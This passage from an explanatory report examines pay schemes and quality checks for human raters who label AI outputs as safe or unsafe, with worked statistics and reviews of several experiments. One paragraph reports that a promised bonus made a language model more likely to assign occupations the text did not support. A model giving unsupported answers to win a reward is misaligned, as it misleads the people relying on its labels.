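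In the simplest version, the rater treats a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin on the others. The company can't see η. It announces a contract, meaning a rule that turns the results of n checked items into pay. The rater then either declines, if other work is more attractive, or accepts and picks whichever η suits the rater best. The rater's satisfaction is

G(w) − E(η)

where w is the pay, G is how much the rater values it and E is the cost of effort. E rises ever more steeply, so going from 95% to 96% careful costs more than going from 50% to 51%. Each checked item passes with probability (1 + cη) / 2. (This c is not the threshold measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and describes how informative a check is.) Even with perfect checks, a rater who flips coins throughout passes half of them.

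That last fact means the company must pay a lot for careful work. Suppose a session's effort costs the rater 4η² dollars, c is 0.96, the rater could earn $12 elsewhere and the company wants η = 0.9. At that level, extra care costs the rater $7.20 per unit of η, while each unit raises the share of checks passed by only 0.48. The company must therefore offer $7.20 / 0.48 = $15 for a full score, on top of a base payment of $1.26. The careful rater expects $15.24, which covers the $12 and the $3.24 cost of effort. A rater who flipped coins would expect $8.76, less than the $12 available elsewhere.

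Only $1.26 of that pay is guaranteed, which many employers and ethics boards would find unacceptable. If the company instead guarantees about $10 and offers a $5 bonus for a full score, the same rater picks η = 0.3. The example is more pessimistic than reality because it assumes a rater with no conscience and no interest in the work, but it suggests why a small bonus on top of a decent wage might achieve little.

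The number of checks doesn't matter to a rater who cares only about average pay. Such a rater will accept the contract even if the company checks a single item and pays either $1.26 or $16.26. Most people would want extra pay for taking that gamble, so both papers assume a risk-averse rater, who values each additional dollar a little less than the one before. More checks make pay more predictable, which leaves the company with less risk to compensate the rater for. In the example, the standard deviation of pay is $3.78 with one check and $0.38 with a hundred.

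The main result in Liu, Wang and colleagues concerns how quickly this loss shrinks. They compare the company's payoff with what it could get if it observed η directly:

- if pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract has a faster rate;
- if the rater gets a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), which is slower.

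Going from 25 to 100 checks would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, and to about 42% with a pass mark. Besides risk aversion and rising effort costs, the proof assumes that pay stays within fixed limits, the checks are independent and alike, and the ideal η lies strictly between 0 and 1. The company must also know the rater's costs and attitude to risk well enough to predict what the rater will do, and in practice no company does. The rates apply as n grows large and omit constant factors, so they can't show which contract is cheaper with 20 golden questions.

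Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the pass-mark result to a broader class of statistical tests and explain why the rate is slow. If a rater's effort were fixed safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the checks increased. But a rater who knows that more checks make bad luck less likely will work closer to the pass mark, which keeps some of the risk of failing.

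Small numbers show the same behaviour. Here a rater faces 20 perfectly informative checks, with either $0.25 for each one passed or $5 for passing at least 18:

| Share of items treated carefully | Expected pay at $0.25 each | Expected pay with the $5 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.50 | $0.00 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $0.46 |
| 80% | $4.50 | $3.38 |
| 90% | $4.75 | $4.62 |
| 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |

With proportional pay, ten more percentage points of care always earn $0.25. With the pass mark, going from 80% to 90% earns $1.24, but going on to 100% earns only $0.38 more, so it makes sense to stop at around 90%. A rater who doubts they can reach 18 may not try at all. But the pass mark pays nothing to someone who guesses at random, and it creates a strong incentive for anyone close to passing. Liu, Cai and colleagues also argue that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over the level of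 effort, which proportional pay does not guarantee.

### Golden questions that reveal effort

In the model, how much each check reveals matters as much as the number of checks. The value of one check is proportional to c² / (1 − c²η²), where η is set to the level the company wants. At η = 0.9, one check with c = 0.95 is worth nearly eleven checks with c = 0.5.

Expert spot checks on preference data tend to have a low c, because the expert and a perfectly careful rater may prefer different responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected items per rater to tell careful from less careful work with reasonable confidence. On the fourth, where most choices were clear, it would need far fewer.

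Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for golden questions. First, each must have an answer that is certain, because if careful people would split evenly on a question, nobody can tell a careful answer from a random guess. Second, golden questions must look like the rest of the batch, because raters who can recognise them will save their effort for them. The model relies on this when it uses effort on golden questions to measure effort on the other questions.

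To find golden questions, they take the items where a reward model is most confident about which response people would prefer, and suggest that human experts filter these further. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because a small set is easier for raters to attack. They also cite work on collusion, in which workers share what they know about which questions are golden. When they tried the method on a crowdwork site, each participant chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden. They offered a base payment and a bonus half as large.

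The two requirements are hard to meet together. The items with the most certain answers are usually the easiest, and the two golden pairs in that trial each had an estimated preference probability above 0.9999. A rater who skims may get such a pair right and still miss a harm in the fourth paragraph of a long reply, in which case the bonus rewards skimming. Planted faults can help because the team can place one deep in a long reply.

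### Paying raters to agree

A team without reference labels can pay each rater for giving the same answer as another rater. Suppose a rater thinks an item is probably unsafe but expects 70% of the others to say "safe". With a $0.50 bonus for matching one randomly chosen rater, the expected payments are:

- "safe": 0.70 × $0.50 = $0.35
- "unsafe": 0.30 × $0.50 = $0.15

The rater's confidence that the item is harmful doesn't affect the calculation. Paying raters to match a majority increases the pressure to answer "safe". With a panel of five other raters, "safe" wins the vote 84% of the time, so the expected payments become $0.42 for answering "safe" and $0.08 for answering "harmful". A rater who notices a harm that most people overlook stands to lose the most pay by reporting it.

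The laziest strategy is to give the most common answer without reading. In the earlier table, a rater who is the only one doing this earns $0.37 an item, compared with $0.34 for one who reads. If everyone does it, everyone earns the full $0.50. Agreement would then be perfect, so a team that judged quality by agreement between raters would not notice the problem.

An agreement bonus is defensible for items on which careful people nearly always reach the same verdict and expect others to do the same. But reference labels are also easiest to write for those items.

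### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The trouble with an agreement bonus is that it favours whatever answer is common. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each rater gives an answer and also estimates what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who answers k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

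where x̄ⱼ is the share of raters who gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, yⱼ is this rater's own prediction and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards an answer that turns out to be surprisingly common. The second rewards an accurate prediction and is 0, its maximum, when the prediction is exactly right.

The method relies on people treating their own reaction as evidence of how others react. Suppose raters who find an item unsafe expect 30% of the pool to say "unsafe", while raters who find it safe expect only 15% to. If 30% do say "unsafe", the geometric mean of the predictions is about 18.5%. Saying "unsafe" then scores ln(0.30 / 0.185), or +0.49, and saying "safe" scores −0.14, even though most raters say "safe". If only 15% say "unsafe", as the second group expects, that answer scores −0.10 and "safe" scores +0.03. Each group therefore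 expects to score highest by answering truthfully.

Prelec proves that truthful answers maximise a person's expected score even if they believe they are in the minority. The proof requires a large pool of people who start from shared assumptions, and the others must also answer truthfully. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method with real pay on questionnaires that asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The paper reports that the method induced truth-telling.

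A lazy rater could still collect most of the prediction score by entering the batch's usual flag rate for every item, but without reading the items they couldn't tell which answer will be more common than predicted. Raters can gain more by coordinating, because if a group all answer "unsafe" and predict that hardly anyone will, the first part of their score rises sharply. Setting α to 1 prevents this if the whole pool colludes, because the scores then sum to zero.

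The scheme also has practical problems for safety rating. Raters must answer a second question for every item, which adds work, and the usual three to five raters per item are far too few to give stable shares for each answer. The condition that raters share assumptions is also doubtful for the items that divide them most. If every rater already knows from experience how people will split over a racial joke, the split surprises no one, both answers score about 0, and raters have no incentive to answer honestly. Even where the scheme works, it rewards sincere opinions, so it may suit borderline items but is a poor way to check whether raters are applying a written policy.

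### Paying raters to repeat themselves

The tasks in *Gibbs Sampling with People* had no right answers. Participants moved a slider until a colour matched a word such as "lavender", chose between two colours, or rated a match on a four-point scale. In most of the experiments, Harrison and colleagues therefore paid a bonus for consistency, as a stand-in for quality. After the main trials, each participant repeated 4 to 8 of them, chosen at random. For two-way choices, the score was the percentage of repeats with the same answer. For sliders and scales, it was the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of answers put the items in the same order. The bonus ranged from nothing for chance performance to $1 for perfect consistency.

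Harrison and colleagues told participants only to concentrate and that they would earn a bonus in proportion to a "quality score". They kept this vague so that people wouldn't game one aspect of quality.

Their reasoning was that someone who pays attention will usually repeat an answer, while someone who answers at random won't. That holds for truly random answers. But a rater who calls every item "unsafe" repeats every answer and earns the full dollar. So does a rater who flags only replies that contain the word "knife". A rater who is systematically too lenient towards one kind of harm also loses no pay, because the bias is the same both times. The correlation version can also miss a change in a rater's standard. If a rater scores every repeated item one point higher than before, the order is unchanged and the correlation is still perfect.

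An honest rater can lose money when the bonus rewards giving the same answer twice. Someone who is unsure about an item and would flag it 40% of the time will repeat their answer only 52% of the time. They can raise their bonus by adopting a crude rule or keeping notes of earlier answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues nevertheless favour repeats over expert checks for preference data. In their model, a careful rater agrees with their own earlier answer far more reliably than with an expert's, so c is higher and the company needs fewer checks. This conclusion depends on their assumption that careless raters choose between the two answers at random. When raters compare two responses, the team can protect that assumption fairly easily by swapping the order on the second showing, so that a rater who always picks the first response contradicts themselves. A single item marked "safe" or "unsafe" has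 no order to swap, so a rater who always says "safe" would look perfectly careful. A consistency bonus for safety ratings therefore needs to be combined with golden questions split evenly between safe and unsafe items, because such a rater would get half of them wrong.

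## What experiments on rater pay have found

Few experiments have tested how strongly people respond to a bonus when doing work that resembles safety rating. The ones described here paid people to check facts, choose the safer of two replies, correct figures taken from company reports, or answer exam questions. None had raters judge single outputs as safe or unsafe both with and without a bonus, which is the comparison a safety team would most want.

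### Double pay for accurate fact-checking

The most detailed test comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of how people and an AI system could share the work of checking a chatbot's facts. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority judgement became the reference label. Crowdworkers from Prolific, a website that supplies study participants, then judged the same sentences with the help of web searches.

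The analysis treated the crowdworkers' answers "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require assessment" as the same verdict. It counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake whatever the reference label was, so raters who honestly reported doubt always lowered their measured accuracy.

Jain and colleagues call fact-checking a safety problem because false statements can lead users into unsafe decisions, but their raters judged only whether a sentence was true. A representative sentence was that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae", which anyone can look up. The study is therefore better evidence on whether pay makes raters more diligent than on whether it improves their judgement of harm.

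Raters earned an hourly rate. In the bonus groups, that pay doubled for anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. One bonus group worked without AI help. Another saw search results and quotations that an AI fact-checker had found, and a third also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Each had a counterpart that did the same work without the offer. The results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident:

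| Help from the AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% | .302 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% | .749 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower | .541 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bonus had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05, and all of these p-values are well above that.

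These results do not rule out a useful gain from bonuses. Jain and colleagues don't state how many people were in the bonus groups, but the groups without a bonus averaged 72 people, who rated about 36 sentences each. For raters without AI help, the reported standard error implies a range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8. That comparison is also the most trustworthy, because both groups worked at the same time. The two bonus groups with AI help worked a week later than the groups they were compared with, and Jain and colleagues warn that rater performance can vary with the time of day or week.

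Raters who could earn the bonus took longer over each sentence. They may have been trying harder, but the bonus rule also gave them a reason to go slowly. A rater who is right 70% of the time has an 11% chance of getting at least 80% of 36 sentences right. Six sentences are enough to qualify, and on six the chance rises to 42%, because luck matters more in a short run. The basic pay was hourly, so rating fewer sentences did not reduce it. A team that copies this bonus should set a fixed number of items that count towards it.

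Asking more people helped more than the bonus did. In an earlier round with no bonus, individual raters were right on 75.1% of all 1,918 sentences. A majority vote among an average of 5.5 raters per sentence was right on 80.6% (or 84.7%, according to the appendix). A team with a fixed budget could therefore reasonably spend it on extra ratings first. But a majority vote corrects only mistakes that raters make independently. If most raters are too reluctant to call sentences inaccurate, the majority vote will have the same bias.

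### A possible gain on harder sentences

One comparison did favour the bonus. On the roughly 110 of 280 sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, raters without AI help were right 61.4% of the time with no bonus and 67.1% of the time with one (p = .049). Jain and colleagues suggest that the bonus improved performance on harder examples, since raters without AI help also found these sentences harder than the rest.

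The p-value for the gain is only just below the usual cut-off of .05, and it is one of eight in the paper's discussion of the bonus. One of the others, for the influence of the AI's verdicts, is below .001. If none of the remaining seven effects, including the gain, were real and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below .05 about 30% of the time. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives .34. The gain also rests on few answers. At the pace of the groups without a bonus, each person would have judged only six or seven of these sentences.

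The bonus may also have shifted raters' threshold for saying "inaccurate" without improving their skill. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on the sentences that the AI got wrong but by only 1.6 points overall, so it must have fallen slightly on the others, from 71.3% to roughly 70%. A threshold shift could produce this pattern if most of the AI's mistakes were false sentences that it had called accurate. Raters more willing to say "inaccurate" would do better on those sentences and worse on true ones. Comparing accuracy on true and false sentences separately would test this, but Jain and colleagues report only the combined figure.

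The bonus also did not stop raters from following the AI's mistakes. Among raters who could earn it, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on sentences the AI got wrong than those who worked alone. Jain and colleagues had expected some improvement, because a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger rewards reduced this kind of over-reliance. If raters see an automated judge's label before giving their own, a bonus may not keep the two labels independent.

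### Choosing the safer of two replies

The experiment most similar to safety rating is the small trial by Liu, Cai and colleagues, who developed the method for choosing golden questions described in the previous section. It used items from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and paired chatbot replies with human safety labels. The questions included how to smuggle weapons across a border and how to bully a classmate anonymously. Participants had to pick the reply less likely to "harm or offend society".

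Ninety people from Prolific each judged nine pairs, and everyone could earn the same bonus by getting both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the question as an attention check and told them which reply to select. Accuracy on the seven remaining pairs was:

| Golden questions | People who passed both | People who failed at least one | Gap |
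|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The comparison can't show whether the hidden golden questions had more influence on how people worked, although Liu, Cai and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that they did. Careful people tend to do well on both golden and ordinary questions, whatever they earn, so a gap would appear even if nobody cared about the bonus. Measuring influence would require comparing the averages of the two groups, with all 45 people in each included. Measuring the effect of the bonus would also require a group that wasn't offered one.

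The evidence is weak even on which questions better identify careful people. Each person was scored on only seven pairs, so one answer changes a person's score by 14 percentage points. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than the standard error of about 5 points expected from chance alone.

Another problem with the attention checks was that Liu, Cai and colleagues chose at random which reply people had to select, so it could be the harmful one. One check in the published version requires a reply that explains how to humiliate an ex-partner on social media. Someone who ignored the added instruction and chose the safer reply, as the main instructions required, would have failed the check and lost the bonus. If careful people did this, their good work on the other pairs made the checks look less useful.

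The trial supports using hidden golden questions to decide whose work to check more closely. People who missed one of the two questions made mistakes on 18.9% of the other pairs, compared with 7.8% for people who passed both. Discarding all ratings from people who missed one would still throw away mostly correct answers. The pairs were easy, since the researchers had kept only those where a reward model strongly agreed with the existing human choice. How well two golden questions predict performance on difficult items is unknown.

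### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger, randomised experiment. Each of 2,784 people looked at ten tables from company reports and decided whether the greenhouse-gas figure shown above each table, supposedly from an AI, matched it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong. They scored people on the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

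Beck and colleagues paid every participant £1.95. They also told half of the participants, chosen at random, that the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a £0.75 bonus. The researchers had preregistered their prediction that the bonus would improve accuracy.

Beck and colleagues found that the offer had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, the number of corrections or either type of mistake. People who saw the offer marked slightly more suggestions as wrong, including some correct ones, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter.

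Unlike the DeepMind study, this one was large enough to make the lack of an effect informative. Beck and colleagues tested another change in the same experiment, and accuracy was 68% with it and 66% without it, a significant difference (p = .028). The experiment would therefore probably have detected a gain of more than two or three percentage points from the bonus.

But the bonus was a weak incentive. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, so its expected value was 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the basic pay. People who doubted they could finish in the top tenth had little reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. The result is good evidence against small prizes for top performers, but it doesn't show what a larger bonus within everyone's reach would do.

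### Ten cents for each correct answer

The most favourable result comes from two pilots for *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which measured how well people answer multiple-choice exam questions with and without a chatbot. In the first, 100 people received a flat $5. In the second, 60 received $5 plus a bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30.

Chang and colleagues made 27 comparisons between the pilots, one for each combination of three levels of mathematics, three chatbots and three ways of working (alone, with the chatbot after a first attempt, or with the chatbot from the start). The group with the bonus scored higher in 19 of them and about 3 points higher overall. It also had slightly longer conversations with the chatbot, which fits with people trying a little harder.

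If each comparison were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur about 5% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the same people contributed to several comparisons. Chang and colleagues also didn't randomly assign people to the two pilots, so the second group may have been better at mathematics. The gain is plausible, but the pilots can't show that the bonus caused it.

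Chang and colleagues ran the second pilot partly to check for cheating. They worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up answers with a search engine or another chatbot, and they made participants promise repeatedly not to. They were reassured because the gain was small and because, in 63 of the 66 cases where someone corrected a wrong answer after using the study's chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's.

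Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and transcribing distorted text. At $0.25 per correct answer, every model would have earned a participant more than it cost to run, with an average profit of between $2.66 and $3.92 for 20 attempts at a task. A safety team that pays for each correct rating also gives raters a financial reason to paste the items into a chatbot. If the team then uses those ratings to check an automated judge, it may only be measuring how well two models agree.

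The wording of a payment offer alone can change how language models annotate text. Wang and Song (2026, *When the Text Is Silent*) promised models a bonus for any answer other than "cannot determine". The offer made GPT-5.6 Luna 12.4 percentage points more likely to assign famous people an occupation that the text didn't support, while two other models barely changed. Belotti and colleagues instead offered 23 models money for correct answers and found no detectable effect on accuracy.

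### When more effort helps

Earlier research on crowd work is similarly mixed. Beck and colleagues, who reviewed it, cite a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues as evidence that performance-based pay can increase engagement, but they also cite studies that found no effect, including a 2013 study by Yin and colleagues. Higher fixed pay hasn't consistently improved label quality either. The type of task seems to explain some of these differences.

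Beck and colleagues' own results suggest an explanation, which is that checking again can reveal a swapped digit but can't supply missing accounting knowledge. Participants caught 82% of wrong suggestions with errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those that gave a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the mistake required an understanding of the accounting rules. Accuracy fell to 21% on one table, where the suggestion was correct but seemed wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

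The fact-checking results only partly fit this explanation. Raters who could earn the bonus spent longer on each sentence but didn't clearly improve, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't limiting their accuracy. People can do better than these raters did, however, because raters from the same pool became more accurate after further practice. Knowing how to search and which sources to trust may have mattered more than effort.

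Safety rating includes both kinds of item. A bonus might help raters find a harm buried in a long reply. But a rater who can't recognise a coded slur or interpret an ambiguous policy needs information that a bonus doesn't provide. No experiment described here separates these two kinds of safety item. A team could easily do this by planting some faults that are easy to recognise but buried in the text, and others that are easy to find but take specialist knowledge to recognise.

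### Accuracy and threshold in these experiments

Only one of these studies reports enough to distinguish a gain in sensitivity from a change of threshold:

| Task | Bonus compared with no bonus | Effect on accuracy | Evidence on threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Yes, in separate groups | No significant change | Reports accuracy alone |
| Choosing the safer reply | No | Unknown | None possible |
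| Correcting AI suggestions | Yes, at random | None detected | Reports both types of mistake |
| Answering exam questions | Two separate pilots | About 3 points higher | None possible |

Asking raters to choose between two replies doesn't measure how harmful a reply must be before they call it unsafe, because they must pick one even if they think both are harmful or both are harmless. Multiple-choice exam questions have the same limitation. A bonus that left accuracy unchanged on such tasks could still change how often raters say "unsafe" when they see one reply at a time.

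Beck and colleagues report how often people accepted wrong suggestions and how often they rejected correct ones. The bonus had no significant effect on either rate. If rejecting a suggestion corresponds to flagging an item, the false-alarm rate is the rate of rejecting correct suggestions, and the hit rate is 1 minus the rate of accepting wrong ones.

Another part of the experiment did change people's threshold for rejecting suggestions. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct figure. Those with the extra step rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so they missed more of the AI's errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that included background variables such as age and sex. A team that tracked only accuracy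 might have concluded that the extra step helped slightly.

A rating form that asks for a reason only when the rater answers "unsafe" carries the same risk. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, extra work like this had a clearer effect on people's answers than a cash prize did. A team that needs reasons can collect them from a second group of raters.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than either. About 1,200 participants had completed a survey of these attitudes a week earlier. The more sceptical ones rejected more suggestions, both wrong and correct, and were more accurate overall. Their advantage depended partly on the mix of items, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so rejecting a suggestion was right more often than not. A safety team that recruits raters who distrust AI may see a higher flag rate.

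Time spent on the task shows a similar pattern. In the statistical models, people who took longer missed fewer errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues speculate that looking longer can make people see problems that aren't there, or that slow workers are unsure and flag items to be safe. If either is true, a bonus that slows raters down, as the one in the DeepMind study did, could lead them to flag more harmless outputs even if it also helps them find real harms.

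## Asking the same rater twice

When raters' answers change after a team changes its pay scheme, the team needs to know how many would have changed anyway. Repeat trials can measure this if the team doesn't tell raters which items are repeats.

### How to hide a repeat

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed instructions, in an appendix to *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings.) They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, drawn at random within each type of content. At least 20 other items should separate the two showings, and the second should come in a different session if possible. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 a rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

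They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which they consider enough to estimate each person's consistency reliably. That is optimistic, because if a rater would give the same answer 75% of the time in the long run, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The margin is about 13 points with 40 repeats and about 8 with 100. Twenty repeats might be enough to suspect that someone is clicking at random, and so repeating only half their answers, but not to rank ordinary raters. Short tasks also need a higher percentage of repeats, since 5–8% of 200 items is only 10 to 16.

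A repeated item should look like any other. In a study of annoying phrasing in research papers, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, 2026) took 40 items from early in each annotator's random order, gave them new identifiers and mixed them in among the later items. Raters should not be able to look back at earlier answers, and they should get no bonus for consistency, because that would reward them for keeping notes. Some conversations are so strange that raters will remember them however long the gap, so it helps to ask at the end which items they recognised and to calculate consistency with and without those items.

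The length of the gap between ratings affects how consistent a rater is. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, reviewed 56 papers on language processing that reported within-rater consistency. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the gap. Most of the others repeated items in the same session, and the rest had gaps of a few minutes to a year. Two papers compared several gaps, one on matching words between a sentence and its translation and the other on ratings along a scale. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew.

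If the gap between the two ratings is short, raters may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Over a longer gap, they may forget the guidelines or change their minds. A gap of about a day suits a team checking how consistent the labels in one batch are, but a team checking whether the study would give the same result next month needs a longer one.

If every first showing comes early and every second one late, practice and fatigue will mostly affect the second answers, so it is better to vary the positions of both.

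### Random flips and one-way shifts

The percentage of repeated answers doesn't show which way the other answers changed. Suppose raters judge 100 items twice:

| | Second answer: unsafe | Second answer: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer: unsafe** | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| **First answer: safe** | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| **Total** | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Raters gave the same answer both times in 80 of 100 cases, so within-rater consistency is 80%. The other 20 answers changed, mostly to flagged, which raised the flag rate from 30% to 42%. If the changes had split evenly between flagged and unflagged, consistency would still be 80%, but the flag rate would have stayed at 30%.

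McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. It leaves out the 80 unchanged answers and calculates how often 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4. That would happen about 1.2% of the time (p = .012), so these raters probably became more inclined to say "unsafe". When there are many changes, a common shortcut is to calculate (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction, and to treat a result above 3.84 as significant. The result here is 7.2.

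The fair coin is the right comparison even when unsafe items are rare. If a rater flags an item as unsafe with probability p each time, the chance of answering "unsafe" and then "safe" is p(1 − p), the same as the chance of answering "safe" and then "unsafe". Random wavering therefore produces about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

The test needs at least six changed answers to reach the usual cut-off of .05, because even five changes in the same direction give p = .06. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time would need to see about 30 items again to produce six changes. Pooling several raters gives more changes, but the test treats every change as independent, and one erratic rater could account for most of them.

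Changes can split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" without being random. Suppose ten answers changed to "unsafe" on truly unsafe items and ten changed to "safe" on truly safe ones. McNemar's test gives p = 1, although all 20 changes corrected mistakes. A team with reference labels can avoid this problem by testing safe and unsafe items separately, which shows whether the raters' threshold or their sensitivity has changed.

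### How often people repeat their answers

Researchers rarely check whether the same rater judges consistently. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that did so in an archive of more than 80,000, or less than 0.07%, though they acknowledge that many of the 80,000 had no reason to measure consistency. More than half of the 56 dealt with machine translation, and only one dealt with abusive language.

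They then ran their own test, in which crowdworkers labelled 50 texts as offensive or not, did three other language tasks with 50 items each, and repeated everything two weeks later. The 16 people who finished gave the same label to offensive-language items 74.4% of the time. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had reported a rate of 74.5% for hate speech over a similar period. It also found no sign that switching between English and German made labels less stable. The 2025 experiment used texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so consistency on ordinary items is probably higher.

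Suppose that a rater leans towards one label for each text and gives that label 85% of the time. When asked twice, the rater would repeat 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of labels. Two such raters who leaned the same way on every text would also agree with each other 74.5% of the time. The actual agreement between raters on offensive language was 68.3%, which would mean that two raters leaned in different directions on only about 13% of texts. This model is crude, and two weeks is long enough for people to change their minds. But it suggests that when each rater labels a text only once, much of the apparent disagreement between raters could come from individual raters being inconsistent.

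Raters were very similar in consistency. Across the four tasks, their consistency had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce about 3.1 with 200 repeated items per rater. With only 20 repeated items, chance would produce almost 10. A team that dropped its least consistent raters after 20 repeats would therefore mostly drop people who scored low by chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that repeated ratings could explain why raters disagree. They proposed that an item is subjective if raters are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if raters are neither consistent nor in agreement. To test this, two researchers read the items and labelled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with the agreement figures, so the test did not support the proposal.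 The test was weak, though, because the two researchers barely agreed with each other on two of the tasks (kappa 0.02 and 0.11).

People may be less consistent when they compare chatbot replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether users prefer replies that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) in which they had first called the reply "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) in which they had called it "slightly better".

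Signal detection theory predicts this pattern, because a weak impression is more likely to fall on the other side of the threshold next time. But it could also be chance, since there were so few comparisons that the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. The researchers nevertheless dropped all slight preferences when building and testing their model, leaving 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference.

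The two annotators in the phrasing study, who also co-wrote the paper, judged whether each use of "rather than" annoyed them. Out of 80 hidden repeats each, the first kept 61 labels (76%) and the second kept 67 (84%). Zamaraeva and colleagues used McNemar's test to check for a shift towards or away from "annoying" and found none (p = 1 and p = .5), but the test had almost no chance of finding one because so few labels changed to or from "annoying". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, while the second changed two to it and none from it. With only two changes, the lowest possible p-value is .5.

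The repeats in that study also fell within a single batch. The second annotator found 5.6% of uses in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Repeating some items across batches would have shown whether the annotator judged the same uses more harshly the second time.

| What people judged | Gap | Same answer again | About safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
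| Whether a text is offensive | Two weeks | 74.4% | Closely related |
| Whether a text is hate speech | Similar | 74.5% | Closely related |
| Which chatbot reply is better | Three days | 68.0% | No |
| Whether a phrase is annoying | Later in the same batch | 76% and 84% | No |

None of these studies had people judge the safety of AI outputs twice.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

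Ghafouri and colleagues go further and conclude from inconsistency that some ratings reflect no preference at all. They start from survey research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. An answer from someone who has no opinion is a *non-attitude*, and an opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out is a *constructed preference*. They looked for both in two existing datasets.

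In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%). Only 44 of the 136 were exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and model. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement problems such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

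The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases can't be used to calculate an inconsistency rate. An appendix reports a rate of 55% for near-identical items, based on 43,933 pairs. If those pairs matched only on the prompt, some would contain different replies, which raters have good reason to score differently.

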